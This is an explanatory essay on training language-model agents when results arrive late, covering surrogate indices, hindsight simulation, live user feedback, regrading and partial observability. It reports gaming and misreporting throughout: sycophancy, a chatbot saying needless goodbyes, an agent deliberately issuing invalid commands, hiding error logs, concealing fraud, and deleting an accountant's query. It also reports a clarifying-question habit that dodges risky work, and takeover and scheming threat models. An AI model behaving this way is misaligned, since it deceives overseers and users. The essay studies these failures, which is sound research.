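If the old model sent a trial invoice in 10% of migrations and the new one would do so in 30%, each old case with a trial invoice counts three times. This weighting doesn't work if the old model never sent one, because there are no such cases to weight.

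Correcting a whole attempt means multiplying the ratios for all its actions. If the new model is just 1% less likely than the old one to take each of 3,000 actions, the product is 0.99³⁰⁰⁰, or about one in twelve trillion, so the attempt has almost no effect on training. GRPO avoids this by correcting each token separately, which is more practical but less exact. It normally stops learning from a token once that token's ratio falls outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2.

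In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) tested how much GRPO can reuse each batch of attempts. In a run of 4,096 updates, standard GRPO collects fresh attempts every four updates, or 1,024 times. Their version collects them only four times and makes 1,024 updates on each batch. If each batch's results took 30 days to arrive, this would cut the total wait from 84 years to 120 days, because training would wait for four batches instead of 1,024.

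With heavy reuse, the usual limits on the ratio threw away much of the data, and accuracy levelled off early. Widening the range to between 0 and 5 brought fast progress followed by a collapse, which Tian and colleagues traced to the failed attempts. Hundreds of updates lowered the probability of the same failed answers until the model would almost never have begun them. Later tokens in those answers still produced large updates, even though the model no longer reached the points where they occurred. Tian and colleagues therefore dropped a failed attempt as soon as any of its tokens had become extremely unlikely, for example less than a ten-thousandth as likely as when the old model wrote it. With that rule, the method matched or beat standard GRPO on average accuracy for four of five models.

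In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), however, accuracy fell for all three algorithms tested as the number of updates per batch rose from 4 to 16. The paper's correction raised accuracy at every number of updates tested but did not stop the decline.

Tian and colleagues' tests also used mathematics problems, whose answers are much shorter than a migration of three thousand actions. A longer attempt has more tokens that could become extremely unlikely, so their rule would probably discard more of the failed migrations. However well the correction works, the results still measure an earlier model's actions. If the new model has stopped misplacing the tax status but has started giving two customers the same invoice number, December's results for the old model won't reflect the new mistake.

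### Predicting the late result from early measurements

The usual substitute for waiting is a *proxy*, something measurable now that stands in for a result that comes later. Economists face the same problem when they want to know how a training course affects people's earnings over a decade. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one prediction:

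μ(s, x) = E[ Y | S = s, X = x ]

Y is the late outcome, S is the set of early measurements, and X is whatever was known beforehand. The index μ is the average late outcome among past cases with the same early measurements and background. In a randomised experiment, where W is 1 for people who got the treatment and 0 for the others, the estimated effect on the late outcome is

τ = E[ μ(S, X) | W = 1 ] − E[ μ(S, X) | W = 0 ]

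Suppose a developer has records of two hundred old migrations. Those with matching balances and few complaints in the first week averaged £300 in year-end corrections, and the rest averaged £2,000. The developer can then use one of those two figures as an estimate for a new migration after its first week.

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-assistance programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, which raised employment by 6.4 percentage points over nine years of follow-up. They built the index from data on 13,725 people at three other sites and applied it to the first six quarters of data from Riverside, which gave an estimate of 6.1 points. The programme's effect faded with time, so assuming that the effect seen in those six quarters would last gave an estimate of 11.7 points. With only one quarter of data, the index gave 1.1 points. The method therefore came close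 to the nine-year result seven and a half years early, but it needed a year and a half of data to do so.

The index is right only under certain conditions. One is *surrogacy*, which means that the treatment W affects the late outcome Y only through the early measurements S. Among cases with the same S and X, W should not help predict Y.

The wrong tax field breaks this condition. Let W be 1 if the agent puts the charities' status in the field that the new system ignores, and 0 if it uses the right one. The early measurements are the April checks, and both versions pass them. The index therefore predicts the same December for both, and the estimated effect of the mistake is zero. Athey and colleagues give a formula for the part of the effect that the index misses:

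missed effect = E[ (μ₁ − μ₀) · ρ(S, X)(1 − ρ(S, X)) / (ρ(X)(1 − ρ(X))) ]

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average late outcomes with and without the treatment among cases with the same early measurements. ρ(S, X) is the probability that a case had the treatment, given those measurements and the background, and ρ(X) is the probability given the background alone. If half the migrations contain the mistake and the April checks don't help identify which ones, both probabilities are 0.5 and the fraction equals 1. If the mistake costs £1,000 in December, the missed effect is then the full £1,000.

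Adding a trial invoice to the early measurements would solve this. The invoice shows with near certainty which field the agent used, so ρ(S, X) is close to 0 or 1 and the fraction shrinks towards zero. But the past cases must include some that failed the trial invoice, or the developer can't estimate how much a failure worsens the outcome.

That requirement is part of a condition called *comparability*, which holds when the early measurements predict the late outcome in the new cases just as they did in the old ones. Athey and colleagues use advertising to show the danger of relying on one measurement. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them often went on to buy. A clickbait advertisement draws clicks from people who aren't interested in the product, so an index based on clicks predicts too many sales.

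Reinforcement learning makes this problem worse. The surrogate index estimates the effect of a treatment already chosen, but if a developer uses the index as a reward, each update changes the treatment to raise the early measurements. Matching balances may have been a good sign when careful contractors did the migrations and also tested the invoices, but they are a weaker sign when an agent has been trained for thousands of rounds to make balances match.

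The developer also can't check the conditions without late results. Athey and colleagues prove that their main conditions can't be tested when one dataset has the treatment and the other has the late outcome. They could test surrogacy in Riverside because they had all nine years of data, and it failed when they used three or fewer quarters of data. They recommend building a library of early measurements that have correctly predicted late outcomes in several studies. For agents, this means waiting for the December results at least once for each kind of task, and perhaps again when a new model makes different mistakes.

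### Simulating the result before asking for a rating

Someone who rates a chatbot's advice straight after getting it has to guess how the advice will turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, pointed out that the advice itself influences the guess. They call the value that the person expects the *foresight value*. Slightly simplified, it is

V_foresight = E_{s ~ b}[ U(s) ]

U(s) is how well things go for the person from then on if the world is in state s, and b is what the person believes about the world after the conversation. A chatbot can raise this value by giving better advice or by making the person too optimistic. The *hindsight value* uses a different source for s:

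V_hindsight = E_{s ~ w}[ U(s) ]

Here w is a world model, a program that predicts what is true or will happen. It makes its prediction without seeing what the chatbot told the person.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Buying the cheapest suitable one is worth 1, and buying an unsuitable one is worth −1. The chatbot wrongly says that a certain set has 8K, and the customer is 95% sure of this. The foresight value of buying it is 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.9, and the hindsight value is −1.

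Liang and colleagues developed Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), in which the rater sees a simulated outcome before giving a rating. They tested it in online shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. The chatbots were smaller models with access to a table of each option's features, which the customer could not see. The customer talked to the chatbot and chose one of three options or none. It was then told how the choice had turned out, for example whether the television had 8K, before judging which of two shops had served it better. Training used 10,000 of these comparisons for each setting.

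One shopping chatbot, trained on ratings taken right after the conversation, ended training with an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the true value of its customers' choices averaged −0.71. Training with simulated hindsight lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised the true value to 0.18. The true value was still 0.12 when the small model acted as its own world model, so the simulation didn't have to be very accurate to help.

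They also tested two trained chatbots with 200 people. Each person went through one shopping scenario and rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
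| True value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most worrying for anyone who trains on immediate ratings, because it shows almost no difference between the two chatbots. However, the experiment has little to do with delayed outcomes. The median participant finished in just under five minutes, participants did not take a television home, and the chatbot's table contained the deciding fact from the start. Liang and colleagues showed that raters judge better when they know a fact the chatbot could have hidden, but not that a model can predict facts that nobody has yet.

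A simulated future can reveal only the consequences of what is already in the simulator. If a simulated year-end for the shop includes the rule that the new system ignores that tax field, the error will show up. If the simulated system reads the field, the simulated accountant will find nothing wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that a chatbot has no incentive to distort the world model's errors, since its words don't affect those errors. But an agent can still learn to take actions whose results the simulator overrates, and training will strengthen those actions if the simulator makes the same error every time.

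The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if it stops after N steps, the error in comparing two policies is at most

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards per step, and γ is the discount, the factor by which each further step counts for less. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount of 0.9, the bound is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50, when the largest possible total is 10. If December's tax bill matters as much as April's balances, γ is close to 1 and the simulation has to reach December.

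In one failed case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended one for $950 and didn't mention another with adjustable racks for $770. In the simulated outcomes, buyers learned whether the product they bought was suitable, but nothing about the products they hadn't bought. The training therefore gave the chatbot little incentive to mention the cheaper machine.

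*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) describes a simulation in which consequences take weeks to develop. An agent buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler over 90 simulated days. If it delivers too little to a restaurant, the restaurant orders less in the following weeks, and after three weeks of 10% shortfalls the wholesaler loses two-thirds of that restaurant's business. In an early training attempt, optimising a daily score for restocking raised that score but lowered a 90-day measure.

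Bansal and colleagues then trained an open model on continuations of earlier simulated quarters. On a business left out of training, the share of quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from 25% to 8%. Average profit rose by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so the increase could be chance.

They also found that information about late results isn't always enough to make an agent act. Nine leading models without this training ran 323 quarters. In 69 of those quarters, the agent wrote down that its own shortfalls were driving orders away. It also extended protection against shortfalls to all its restaurant and catering customers within three days in only 12 of the 69. The agents could discover the link between shortfalls and orders only because the simulation's designers knew about it and had put it in.

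### Training on users' live responses

Companies with millions of users can skip the simulation and train on how people respond, provided that they respond soon. At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for first-day behavior that predicted whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would still be active 8 to 14 days later. They report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that the best predictor was the heart reaction. When the share of replies that got a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained chatbots to get more of them.

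In a live test, the chatbot trained with the most weight on hearts got 28% more hearts. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%, and the share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. People often give a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have a heart. The chatbot had learned to say goodbye to people who weren't leaving. When people gave hearts for good conversations, first-day hearts may well have predicted who would come back, but there is no reason to expect the same of hearts prompted by a needless goodbye. The live test counted hearts and did not measure whether people came back.

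In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began withdrawing it on Monday. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

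According to OpenAI's fuller account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it.

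The episode is only partial evidence about delay, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its diagnosis an early assessment. Waiting longer for the ratings might not have helped either, since some people enjoy flattery for months. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also could not include the results of acting on bad advice. OpenAI found the problem within days partly because it was visible in ordinary conversations and 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. A shop's faulty migration would be harder to notice, because it has only one owner, who is satisfied with the work until December.

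Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has trained on live responses with very short delays. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

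0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so it pays to make one only when p is above 25%. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Cursor later used a similar method for Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming requests. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a full cycle takes about five hours and users typically respond within an hour of an edit. In live tests, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Because the cycle is short, the data comes from a model close to the current one. The researchers consider this important because the signal is noisy even then.

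| Training loop | Time per round | 100 successive rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's edit suggestions | 1.5 to 2 hours | 6 to 8 days |
| Composer | About 5 hours | 3 weeks |
| FutureWorld | About a day | A little over 3 months |
| Results after 30 days | 30 days | 8 years |
| The tax error, from April to December | 8 months | 67 years |

Short cycles made reward hacking easier to correct, though they did not prevent it. Composer's training at first discarded any attempt with an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue invalid commands on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both habits and changed the reward. If feedback had taken eight months to arrive, either habit could have lasted for as long as the model was in use.

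Jackson and colleagues argue that if the reward accurately captures what users want, raising it must lead to a better model. For outcomes that appear late, meeting that condition requires much the same thing as Athey and colleagues' surrogacy condition. For example, a programmer may keep an edit because it works today, then discover next year, when the shop opens its second branch, that nobody can follow the code.

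Cursor expects to receive feedback more slowly as agents work for hours in the background. Jackson and colleagues think the feedback will also become clearer, because the user will judge a complete result rather than a single edit. That is plausible for faults the user can see on returning to the work, but not for faults that appear months later.

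## Regrading old actions once results are known

The developer can score a migration in April using the best guess available, update the model at once, and change the score when the accountant finds the tax error in December. *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), an essay by Ajeya Cotra on how advanced AI might escape human control, lists a basic version of this among the safety measures that developers already use. Developers look for bad actions that accidentally earned a good score, and change that score to a large negative one.

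In a discussion with readers, Cotra described a broader approach in which developers would reward each action immediately with their best guess, then keep editing the reward as information came in, for good work as well as bad. She considered this a fairly natural default, because grading an action as late as possible teaches a model to plan further ahead, and developers want that skill. One reader had expected a company in a hurry to prefer quick training and end up with a model more short-sighted than its managers. Cotra replied that regrading doesn't slow training, since a good enough score is always available. The reader deferred to her, but remarked that a model that cares about results months away seems close to a major danger.

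### A first guess and later corrections

The length of an episode doesn't limit how late its grade can be. An agent might spend one hour setting up the shop's invoices and get a score the same afternoon, and the developer can still change that score in December. One way to do so is to keep a record of the attempt and make a second update for the difference:

Δθ = α · (R_new − R_old) · ∇ log π(a | h)

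In the earlier example, skipping the trial invoice earned the agent a reward of 0.02 in April and would earn it −0.5 in December. The April update strengthens skipping, and the December update weakens it. If the policy were the same on both dates, the two rewards would add up to −0.48, which a developer who knew the full outcome in April would have used.

But the policy will have changed. In the two-option softmax policy from the email example, the gradient for an action is proportional to 1 − π(a). If months of training on April scores have raised the chance of skipping from 50% in April to 99%, this factor has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01, and the same correction moves the policy a fiftieth as far. Reweighting the old attempt for the change in policy only roughly doubles the correction. The accountant's discovery is probably more useful as a new test, because adding a trial invoice to the April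 check would give every later attempt the right score immediately.

Regrading also depends on somebody reporting the result. If a fraction q of the faulty migrations ever produce a report, the average reward for skipping is

0.02 − 0.5q

so training still strengthens the habit unless reports come back from more than 4% of them. *Position* (2026), a paper on training language models for users' well-being, describes a similar imbalance in chatbots, where engagement is easier to measure than lasting effects on someone's life. A developer could compensate by following up a random 2% of migrations and counting each correction fifty times. The average would then be right, but a handful of cases would decide each update.

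### How far ahead training reaches

Under regrading, December's results can change the model even though every attempt ends in April. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether models might behave well in training in order to gain power later, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes the length of an attempt from the period whose consequences affect training. An *intuitive episode* is whatever unit seems natural to the developer, such as a game of chess or a conversation, with a reward at the end. The *incentivized episode* is the period after an action in which training directly penalises the model for neglecting consequences. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode may be much shorter than six months, but it can't be longer, because no update could have responded to anything after training ended.

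If a migration is scored only once, in April, the incentivized episode ends with that check. If the developer keeps correcting scores until the accountant has finished the tax return, the incentivized episode lasts eight months, though few people would call that one episode.

Carlsmith illustrates the difference with a game in which each day counts as an episode. The agent can take 1 point for itself, or take nothing and give 10 points to the next day's agent. If c_t is 1 when the agent gives on day t and 0 when it takes, that day's reward is

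r_t = 10 · c_{t−1} + (1 − c_t)

Giving always lowers the same day's reward by 1 but adds 10 to the next day's. Krueger and colleagues (2020), whose experiments Carlsmith summarises, found that simple agents trained with plain policy gradients learn to take. The update doesn't credit yesterday's choice for the 10 points it added today. If the developer goes back each evening and adds today's reward to yesterday's score, giving loses 1 point and gains 10, so the same algorithm should learn to give.

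Some algorithms can favor actions that bring reward after the intuitive episode, even without regrading. The version of Q-learning that Krueger and colleagues tested estimates the average reward that has followed each action. Suppose an agent gives on nine days of a good ten-day stretch and on one day of a bad one. It starts each day with an average of about 9 inherited points in the good stretch and about 1 in the bad stretch. The average reward is then 8.2 for giving and 2.8 for taking, although taking earns 1 point more on any given day. Carlsmith reproduces results for five Q-learning agents. Three learned to take, while two gave almost 90% of the time, even though the algorithm ignored reward from later days. A developer can therefore create a longer incentivized episode by accident. To check for this, Carlsmith recommends studying the training process closely and running experiments.

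A good forecast can have a similar effect to regrading, because an evaluator who correctly predicted the tax error in April would give almost the same score as one who waited to see it. Carlsmith doesn't think training on forecasts lengthens the incentivized episode, since the late result doesn't itself cause the update, but he notes that such training could also teach a model to pursue distant results.

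The two methods differ in what the agent can gain after April. Suppose it still has access to the shop's email in December. Under regrading, it could protect its score by deleting the accountant's query. If the developer had fixed the score in April, deleting the query would not change it. MONA, a training method that relies on judgements made in advance, removes the incentive to plan for later reward.

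### Whether late rewards produce long-run aims

Cotra argues that regrading selects for agents that care about the longer run. Suppose an agent gives a result n months away a weight of γⁿ. Skipping the trial invoice is then worth 0.02 − 0.5γ⁸ to it, so it will skip the invoice if γ is below about 0.67, which means discounting the future by more than about a third each month. The December correction will then penalize whatever made the agent skip it.

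The correction acts on behaviour, however, and several motives can produce the same behaviour. An agent that sends trial invoices out of habit gets the same score as one that cares about the year-end accounts. Habit might explain good late results from a model that only does migrations, but it is a less plausible explanation when a model does well across thousands of different tasks, since a general concern with what happens later would explain them all.

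Cotra suggested two forms this concern could take. The model might come to care about its final reward, after all the edits, or about something that depends on that reward, such as having more copies of itself in use. In the first case, she argued, it might accept a series of low scores if it ended up in control of the data centre and able to rewrite them.

A reader objected that this assumes the model values reward for its own sake. If it valued what reward usually tracks, such as not hurting people, it would not care about later edits. After Cotra pointed to the second possibility, the reader agreed that regrading would probably make models value later results more, but was still not convinced that the aim would differ much from a long-term version of pleasing people.

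A shop owner would rather hire an agent that aims to get the tax return right in December than one that aims only to load the records. The first agent's aim is longer-term, but a longer-term aim is not necessarily the right one.

Cotra expects a harmful aim because evaluators make mistakes. They sometimes reward a comforting falsehood over an unwelcome truth, so a plainly honest and helpful model would lose points. A model that kept a benevolent aim through training would have to act as if it were maximising reward. Many other aims would lead to the same behaviour, so the scores would not favour the benevolent one. Cotra allows that a drive to help could have a head start because it earns reward early in training, but so could a drive to finish tasks quickly.

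Regrading strengthens one part of this argument by extending the incentivized episode, but weakens another by correcting some of the mistakes that reward dishonesty. A comforting falsehood about the migration, for example, looks worse once the tax bill arrives. Regrading still misses dishonesty that nobody discovers later. *Without specific countermeasures* predicts that penalties after the fact would teach a model to avoid bad actions that people could plausibly punish later, and so would select for patience. In the formula above, a longer wait raises q for an ordinary fault, but q stays at zero for a takeover that leaves people unable to change the scores. Cotra's scenario assumes a company that races ahead with only the simplest safety measures, and even then she is not confident of the conclusion.

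Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, raise a similar concern that does not depend on regrading. They argue that broad goals may appear if developers train models directly on ambitious tasks with long time horizons, such as running an organisation. If a model has an unwanted goal and plans only one step ahead, it acts on that goal during training, and training corrects it. A model that plans further ahead and understands that it is in training may do what the trainers want until training ends, because this protects the goal from correction. Longer-term goals would then be both more likely to form and harder to remove.

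Scoring a model only on short-term results doesn't rule out long-term aims. In Carlsmith's example, developers reward a model for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. The model might learn the goal of collecting as many coins as possible over all time. That goal could earn just as much reward in those ten minutes and might be simpler for a network to represent. Regrading would add direct pressure towards long-term aims, on top of any indirect pressure that already exists.

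Little direct evidence shows how strong that pressure is. A brief search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that trained matching language models on early and late scores and compared what they pursued. Krueger and colleagues' agents were far simpler than a language model, and their game had only two actions. Bansal and colleagues' training seemed to improve how an agent handled delayed consequences, but an agent can handle a 90-day target well without pursuing anything beyond it.

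Ngo and colleagues cite two studies of instrumental aims, such as gaining resources, which help with almost any goal. As they describe them, neither study isolates the effect of later rewards. Pan and colleagues (2023) found that language models fine-tuned to maximise their score in text-based games took the most power-seeking actions. In Perez and colleagues (2022), larger models, and models trained with more reinforcement learning, expressed more desire to acquire resources and preserve their goals.

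A useful experiment would train two copies of a model on the same one-hour tasks, revise only one copy's scores using later results, and then test both on unfamiliar tasks where they could give up something now for a gain months later. The tests should also give both copies a chance to influence the person who revises the scores, because a model that had learned to pursue the task's goal and one that had learned to pursue a high final score might behave the same way in every other situation.

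### A button pressed a year later

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has described a way to use late results without training on them. He was responding to Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), which describes slow, scarce scores as an obstacle to training on very long tasks.

In Byrnes's example, a person gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make money. If the person can later withdraw $1 billion from the same account, they will wait another year before pressing a reward button. During that year they look for law-breaking or any other "funny business", which they alone define. The agent should ask beforehand if it is unsure what counts. Byrnes assumes that the agent is motivated purely by the button and can't yet steal it or brainwash its owner. He concedes that this is rather implausible for an agent that can earn a billion dollars alone, and suggests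 making a successful app as a more modest version.

The button influences the agent's behavior through its planning. An agent that expects an investigation in three years has a reason to avoid fraud today, even if no developer ever uses the result to update the agent. Byrnes argues that Carlsmith's objection would also imply that no one could decide to make a billion dollars and succeed, since nobody practises by doing it hundreds of times. The first people to land on the moon also had no earlier moon landings to train on.

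That is a fair answer to the claim that long projects need equally long training, but it doesn't explain how the agent came to want a button press that is years away. Byrnes thinks eventual human approval is an easy goal to train, but a model that has always been rewarded within an hour might not care about a reward that distant. If the developer uses regrading to teach it to care, the developer also takes on the risks in Cotra's argument.

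Waiting a year reveals many failures that an immediate check would miss. Byrnes points out that a company eventually notices a bad head of marketing because customers stop coming, and a bad head of technology because the website doesn't work. With competent lawyers and accountants, and enough time for the police or public outcry to expose anything subtle, the button's owner doesn't need special skill at judging the agent's decisions. For example, an unpaid supplier would probably complain within the year, and a regulator might open an inquiry.

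The wait catches fewer faults when the agent hides them. If a fraud has a 10% chance of being discovered each month, a one-year wait catches it 72% of the time. If the agent hides it well enough to cut that chance to 1%, the figure falls to 11%. The threat of losing the reward discourages fraud, but it also gives an agent that has already committed fraud a strong reason to hide it for twelve months. Ngo and colleagues describe the same difficulty in training, where penalizing the misbehaviour that people catch may simply teach a model which misbehaviour goes unnoticed.

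A clean report is also harder to verify than a damaging one. Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay made this point about AI reviews of research. A person can usually check an omission that the AI reports, but can't confirm that a paper is missing nothing. Similarly, a forged contract is proof of a problem, but lawyers who find nothing after a year may have missed something.

Carlsmith replied by restating Byrnes's position. On this view, people can evaluate almost everything by waiting to see whether it fails, with exceptions such as bridges and alignment research. An agent that seeks long-term approval would do good-looking work until it took over to get more reward, and nobody could give it a negative reward for the takeover. Byrnes revised this to add that the person giving the reward must hold it back until they are quite sure that things have turned out well. He expected the reward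 button to make trillions of dollars "until catastrophic takeover", and didn't present it as a safe plan.

The button therefore suits work whose failures become visible while people can still recover from them. A business that collapses after six months costs its owner money, but the owner can try again. Waiting is less useful when the harm takes more than a year to appear or falls on people who don't know whom to blame. The staff at the delivery firm, for example, still blame themselves, whereas a cheated investor has good reason to sue.

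## Side effects the principal never sees

The owner learns about the charities' tax error late, but never finds out about the broken connection to the delivery firm. No report of it would arrive even after ten years, so a developer who regrades old attempts would not know there was anything to correct.

Unseen side effects are a case of *partial observability*, in which the evaluator sees only part of what the agent did or caused. The evaluator's score includes a guess about the unseen part, and training uses that score like any other.

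### What the evaluator infers

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyzed the effects of reinforcement learning from human feedback when the person giving the feedback sees only part of what happened and forms a belief about the rest. In this method, the person compares pairs of attempts, and a developer fits a reward function to the person's choices and trains the agent on it. Earlier theory assumed that the person sees everything.

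Let s be everything that happened in an attempt, G(s) its true value to the evaluator, and O(s) what the evaluator sees. After seeing o, the evaluator gives each possible history s′ a probability B(s′ | o). The inferred value of the attempt is

G_obs(s) = Σ_{s′} B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

The evaluator usually prefers the attempt with the higher inferred value, G_obs, and does so more reliably when the difference is large. With enough comparisons, the developer recovers G_obs up to a constant that doesn't matter. Training then favours the policy with the highest average inferred value, J_obs, but the evaluator would want the one with the highest average true value, J.

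The evaluator can be wrong in two directions:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

E⁺ is how far the evaluator overestimates an attempt, and E⁻ is how far they underestimate it. Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to define two kinds of bad behaviour, each relative to a reference policy. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average overestimation than the reference and also a higher J_obs. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation but also a lower J, so the evaluator gets a more accurate picture of worse performance. Their example is a doctoral student who has an hour a week with an adviser. Fifteen minutes would be enough to explain last week's work, but the student spends the whole hour on it and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

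Their main theorem applies when what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. Take a policy that is best by the evaluator's inferences but not truly best, and compare it with one that is truly best but not best by those inferences. The theorem says that the evaluator's favourite must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from the definitions, because for any policy

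J_obs − J = (average E⁺) − (average E⁻)

The policy the evaluator rates highest has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so its J_obs − J is larger. Since this difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, the policy must involve more overestimation or less underestimation.

In their worked example, an agent first installs drivers for an Nvidia graphics card, which is worth 1. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on the card. Success is worth another 10, and failure is worth −5. The agent can also add a short instruction that suppresses error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. The evaluator dislikes hidden failures, so they are worth a further −r.

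The evaluator reads only the log. If it shows that the drivers went in and doesn't mention CUDA, the agent may have stopped there, for a total of 1, or hidden a failure, for a total of −4 − r. If the evaluator thinks a hidden failure has probability p_H, the inferred value is

(1 − p_H) · 1 + p_H · (−4 − r) = 1 − p_H(5 + r)

A failure that appears in the log scores −4, so hiding it scores higher whenever p_H is below 5/(5 + r). Lang and colleagues use r = 1 in their main experiments, which puts the threshold at 5/6. An evaluator who is 80% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure would still score the agent higher for hiding one.

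The formulas give these averages for two of the cases they tested:

| | Stop after the drivers | Install CUDA, normal log | Install CUDA, errors hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CUDA works 50% of the time, p_H = 50%** | | | |
| True value | 1 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Inferred value | −2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| **CUDA works 10% of the time, p_H = 90%** | | | |
| True value | 1 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| Inferred value | −4.4 | −2.5 | −2.9 |

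In the first case, the agent should install CUDA and log any errors, but training favours hiding them, which is deceptive inflation. In the second, CUDA will probably fail to install, so the agent should stop after the drivers. But a very suspicious evaluator reads the short log as a sign of a hidden failure. Training then favours attempting the installation visibly, even though it will probably fail, because this shows that the agent isn't hiding anything. This is overjustification, and it results from the same suspicion that would prevent deceptive inflation.

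Lang and colleagues confirmed both predictions with a simulated evaluator and a very small decision problem. They then gave the training method the evaluator's exact beliefs so it could account for what the evaluator hadn't seen. This produced the truly best policy in three of four cases, though they attributed one of those to luck. In the first case above, the agent still hid its errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the evaluator's choices can't show how much they value one kind of installation over the other. Real evaluators would be harder to model because nobody has a complete set of beliefs about everything that might have happened on a company's computers.

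### Failures at the task and damage outside it

The hidden CUDA error is a failure at the task itself. The evaluator asked for working software and could check whether they had it by trying to run it. The broken connection is a *side effect*, a change in the world that was not part of the task. The migration met every criterion the owner had in mind, and no test of the new system would reveal the problem.

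Lang and colleagues' model covers both cases, but suspicion works differently in the second. Say a successful migration is worth 1. Looking for forgotten connections before switching off the old system costs 0.02 in extra time, and a broken connection does damage that the owner would value at 0.3 if they knew about it. The careful migration is truly worth 0.98 and the careless one 0.70. Both leave the same records in the new system. If the owner draws no conclusion from the extra time, they give both the same probability b of having broken something, and infer

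careful: 0.98 − 0.3b

careless: 1 − 0.3b

The careless migration scores 0.02 higher for every value of b. In the CUDA example, enough suspicion could make an honest log the better choice, because the evaluator could tell an honest log from a silent one. Here suspicion lowers the score of every attempt by the same amount, and this deduction cancels out under GRPO, which compares each attempt with the average of its group.

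The careless migration counts as deceptive inflation unless the owner is already certain that something broke. The definition concerns only what the evaluator comes to believe and what training rewards, so it applies even if the agent never knew that the connection existed, though the name may seem harsh in that case. An agent that overlooks the delivery firm would get the same score as one that notices it and keeps quiet.

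### Penalising change in general

Before language models could act as agents, some researchers hoped to prevent side effects without anyone having to report them. They proposed an *impact penalty*, which is a deduction for changing the world more than the task requires. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the total reward at each step as

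r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

The first term is the task reward. The deviation d measures how far the actual state s differs from a baseline state s′, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. With a suitable β, an agent would walk around a vase to avoid the penalty for breaking it, but would still break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

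Their measure of deviation, *relative reachability*, is the average loss of places the agent could still get to:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ_x max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

R(s; x) is how easily the agent can reach state x from state s, on a scale from 0 to 1, and |S| is the number of states. An earlier measure depended only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline. It gave the maximum penalty for any irreversible act, so an agent that had broken one vase incurred no further penalty for breaking another ninety-nine. The relative reachability penalty keeps rising as more states become unreachable.

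The choice of baseline turned out to be just as important. Krakovna and colleagues compared three:

- **The starting state.** The agent pays for every change since it began, including changes that other people make. In a small simulated sushi restaurant, it took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it.
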